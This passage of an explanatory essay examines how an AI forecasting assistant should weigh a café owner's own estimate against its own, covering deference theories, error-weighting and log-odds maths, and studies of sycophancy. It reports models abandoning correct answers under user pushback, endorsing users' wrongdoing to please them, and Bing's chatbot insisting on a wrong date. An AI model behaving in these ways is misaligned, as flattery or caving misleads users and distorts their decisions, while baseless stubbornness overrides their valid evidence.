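Advice also often depends on conditional forecasts, such as how likely the hospital is to renew if she buys the oven. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

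Even with an accurate conditional forecast, she might not know what effect the oven would have. Suppose cafés that buy bigger ovens keep their contracts more often. The ovens might help, or owners might buy them only once they are confident of renewal. Alexander describes a plan to study such questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

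The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of private evidence in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema this Friday, as he does nearly every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should override that prediction. Meehl thought such cases were real but rarer than experts supposed. People who are free to override a formula tend to do it too often, which makes their results worse.

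William Grove and colleagues (2000) compared predictions by experts with predictions by formulas in 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in between a third and half of the studies, while the experts were clearly more accurate in at most 16%. The experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, so extra information didn't guarantee a better forecast.

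If the café owner has heard from the hospital's catering manager that the renewal papers are ready to sign, she has information that, like the broken leg, could outweigh all the assistant's records. If she only feels that the staff like her soup, the assistant should ask how many other caterers would have said the same just before losing a contract.

### Replacing a forecast or adding to it

Zagzebski defends an account of epistemic authority in which an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons, which philosophers call preemption. The main argument for it is based on track records. If the assistant's forecasts are reliably better than the owner's, combining the two could give a worse result than using the assistant's alone.

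Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues against applying this view to AI. An AI system can miss something the user knows, and its good record may lead her to assume it has already taken her reasons into account. She also often can't see how it reached its answer. If she sets aside her own reasons and the system gives her none, she has nothing to check its answer against and could miss a mistake.

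Lange instead defends a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output is a strong reason that the user adds to her own. On this view, the user should defer by default, but withhold or revisit her deference when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there are signs of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

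This is closer to preemption than its name suggests, because the user ordinarily adopts the AI's answer. The fourth exception matters most for the lunch contract. Lange suggests that a user with new evidence can either give it to the AI and ask it to reassess or weigh it against the AI's answer herself. If the café owner can put her evidence into words, she should usually give it to the assistant, which can then compare it with what it already has.

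A little statistics shows when each view is right. Suppose the owner's and the assistant's forecasts both contain errors, with typical sizes u for hers and m for the assistant's. If the errors are independent and neither of them leans consistently too high or too low, the most accurate weighted average gives her a weight of

m² / (m² + u²)

If her typical error is about 1.7 times the assistant's, then u² is three times m², and her forecast should get a weight of a quarter. Ignoring her forecast would make the average squared error a third larger than using that weight would. The track-record argument therefore fails here, because a worse forecaster can still improve a better one's forecast.

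But the result depends on their errors being independent. If her optimism came from the same newspaper that the assistant read, their errors will tend to coincide, and her forecast adds less. With these error sizes, the best weight on her forecast falls to zero once the correlation between their errors reaches about 0.58. The assistant should then use its own figure, as preemption recommends. The weight she deserves depends on how much she knows that the assistant doesn't, as well as on her skill at forecasting.

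### Combining 80% and 40%

Forecasters often combine probabilities by averaging their log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 80% is odds of 4 and 40% is odds of 2/3. The logarithms of these are about 1.39 and −0.41. With equal weights, the average is

(1.39 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.49

which converts back to about 62%. With a quarter of the weight on the owner's forecast and three quarters on the assistant's, it is

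0.25 × 1.39 + 0.75 × (−0.41) ≈ 0.04

or about 51%. On these figures, the oven is worth about £1,400 with equal weights and about −£800 if she gets a quarter. The choice of weight reverses the advice, even though nobody has changed their forecast.

Averaging the percentages directly would have given nearly the same results, 60% and 50%. The method matters more when one of the forecasts is close to 0% or 100%. If a man thinks there is a 50% chance that his rash is a rare tropical disease and the assistant puts it at 1 in 1,000, the plain average is 25%, while averaging log-odds gives about 3%. The results differ because it takes a lot of evidence to justify a figure as low as 1 in 1,000, and a plain average discards most of that evidence.

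The assistant should show the owner both original forecasts and any combined one. If it tells her only "51%", she won't know that the two forecasts differ or that the answer depends on a weight the assistant chose. It could base the weight on her record, if she has made enough similar forecasts, or show her how the advice changes with different weights.

Her reasons are more useful than her number. Suppose the manager's remark about the papers is three times as likely if the hospital is going to renew as if it isn't. The assistant multiplies its odds of 2/3 by three and gets odds of 2, or 67%, which makes the oven worth buying. If the remark is why she said 80%, the assistant shouldn't also average in her 80%, because that would count the remark twice and, with equal weights, give 74%.

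An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two people start from even odds, hear different and independent pieces of good news, and each arrive at 70%. Their forecasts average 70%, but someone who had heard both pieces of news should be about 84% sure. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) gave this as one reason to push averaged forecasts further from 50%. The assistant can avoid this problem too by asking what evidence the owner's figure is based on.

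There is some evidence that people forecast better when they consult an AI. In a 2024 experiment, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues gave people forecasting questions and a language-model assistant. Those whose assistant gave them forecasts did roughly a quarter better than a control group whose weaker model gave none. One of the assistants also helped even though the researchers had deliberately made it overconfident and prone to ignore base rates. Perhaps talking through a question is useful even with a flawed assistant. But the participants weren't emotionally invested in the answers, as the café owner is.

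### Whether assistants give way

Suppose the owner replies to the assistant's 40% by repeating that she thinks it's 80%. The first time she gave her figure, it was weak evidence, because she might know something, so it was reasonable to give it a quarter of the weight and move to 51%. But if the assistant applies the same rule every time she repeats herself, its estimate rises to 59% and then to 65%. By the second repetition, the estimate would be well past her turning point, even though the assistant had learned nothing new.

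Early tests found that models often changed their answers when users challenged them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested two Claude models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the models often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. That year, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

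A change of answer can still help the user. Aaron Fanous and colleagues (2025) had users rebut answers to maths and medical questions from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models shifted towards the user in 58% of cases, moving to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. The researchers classed both as sycophancy, but a model that corrects a wrong sum when a user supplies the right one has done what she needed, even if it did so too readily.

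Jiseung Hong and colleagues (2025) counted how many turns of repeated pressure it took for 17 models to give way. Larger models and those trained to reason generally held out longer. In debates, asking a model to answer from a third person's point of view reduced sycophancy by up to 64%. The debates tested whether a model would keep defending an assigned position, so they measured steadiness more than accuracy.

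All these models are old, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for today's assistants. The tests are still useful because researchers can repeat them on new models.

*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, to judge whether a model has changed its estimate too much. It compares how models update when a claim is presented neutrally with how they update when a user appears to favour it.

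Suppose the manager's remark should raise the assistant's forecast from 40% to 67%. A model that overreacts might go to 75%, and the owner's obvious hope might then push it to 85%, further from the right answer. A model that underreacts might go only to 50%, and her hope might push it to 60%, which is nearer. *BASIL* found both patterns. Sycophancy increased the error of models that were updating too much, and nearly always reduced it when they were updating too little. In the second group, the pressure offset the underreaction by accident, without improving the models' reasoning, and it would have pushed them the same way if the evidence had been worthless.

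As a simple precaution, the assistant can make its forecast before it considers the user's. The café owner can help by asking "How likely is the hospital to renew?" before she mentions 80%. A developer could have a separate copy of the model make the forecast using only the facts, without the owner's opinion or any sign of what she hopes to hear. These steps would also make the assistant's forecast and the owner's more independent, so averaging them would be more useful.

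### Approving of what users do

An assistant can also flatter people without conceding any fact. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you." This contradicts the user but still tells them what they would like to hear.

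Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. They tested four proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o, and seven open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

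They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that disagreed with them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, and the effects were larger.

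Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more inclined to use it again, so a developer that trains on ratings would be rewarding sycophancy. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its influence, and neither did a colder, more machine-like style. However, the experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving model making people more self-critical.

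This research doesn't measure whether assistants abandon correct forecasts. Most of its cases concern whether someone behaved well, which is neither a forecast nor simply a matter of preference. But the results show that an assistant can respect someone's decision in the wrong way, by praising it. If the café owner decides to buy the oven, the assistant can order it without telling her it's a brilliant idea.

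The assistant should respond differently to three kinds of reply from the owner. If she writes "The manager says the papers are ready to sign", she is giving evidence, and the assistant should raise its estimate. If she writes "I'm telling you, it's 80%", she is repeating herself, and the assistant should keep its estimate. If she writes "I'm buying it anyway", she is making a decision, and the assistant should place the order without changing its estimate.

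Sharma, Laban, Fanous and their colleagues tested replies like the repeated "80%", sometimes mixed with arguments, and *BASIL* tested how models combine evidence with a user's apparent opinion. Cheng and colleagues tested approval. None of these studies tested whether an assistant would help with the oven while still saying that the hospital will probably not renew. An assistant would fail such a test if it changed its stated odds after hearing the decision, whether it lowered them to discourage her or raised them to please her.

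### Contradicting users who are right

A developer could stop an assistant from giving way by making it stubborn. In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for showings of the new *Avatar* film. The chatbot replied that the film hadn't come out yet because the year was 2022, and it rejected the user's corrections, even though the user could check the date on a calendar. Assistants now usually receive the date automatically, but users will always know some things an assistant can't look up, such as what the catering manager said this morning.

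Training against sycophancy can make this kind of mistake more likely. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as giving a user's statement more weight than it deserves as evidence. If developers reduce it without deciding how much weight each kind of information should get, the model becomes less responsive to everything in the conversation. In the café example, the assistant might stop being swayed by the owner's enthusiasm but also ignore the letter from the hospital that she has just pasted in.

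The same model can also change its answers too little in some ways and too much in others. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview by giving them advice after they answered a question. The models were less likely to change their answer when they could see it. They also gave opposing advice more weight, relative to supporting advice, than Bayes' rule prescribes. A single "sycophancy" score would hide this because the two errors can partly cancel out.

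Suppose an assistant disagrees with users about a fact 100 times, and the users are right in 30 of those cases. If it always adopts the user's answer, it will be wrong 70 times, and if it never does, it will be wrong 30 times. Now suppose it changes its answer only when a user offers convincing evidence, which 80% of the users who are right and 10% of those who are wrong can do. It will then be wrong 13 times, including 6 where the user is right but doesn't convince it and 7 where the user is wrong but does. But a test that included only mistaken users would give a perfect score to the assistant that never changes its answer and a lower score to the one that responds to evidence.

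Tests for sycophancy should therefore include users who are right, and vary the evidence separately from how firmly the user insists. A developer could give an assistant the owner's 80% forecast alone, with the manager's remark, or with a signed renewal, and word each version once politely and once angrily. A good assistant's answers would change a lot with the evidence but very little with the tone.

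The assistant can also tell the owner what would change its estimate. Along with its 40%, it could say that a draft contract from the hospital would raise the estimate a lot, and that news of the hospital reopening its own kitchen would lower it. She can then look for evidence instead of repeating herself, for example by ringing the catering manager. If she comes back with a draft contract, the assistant should tell her plainly that its estimate was too low.
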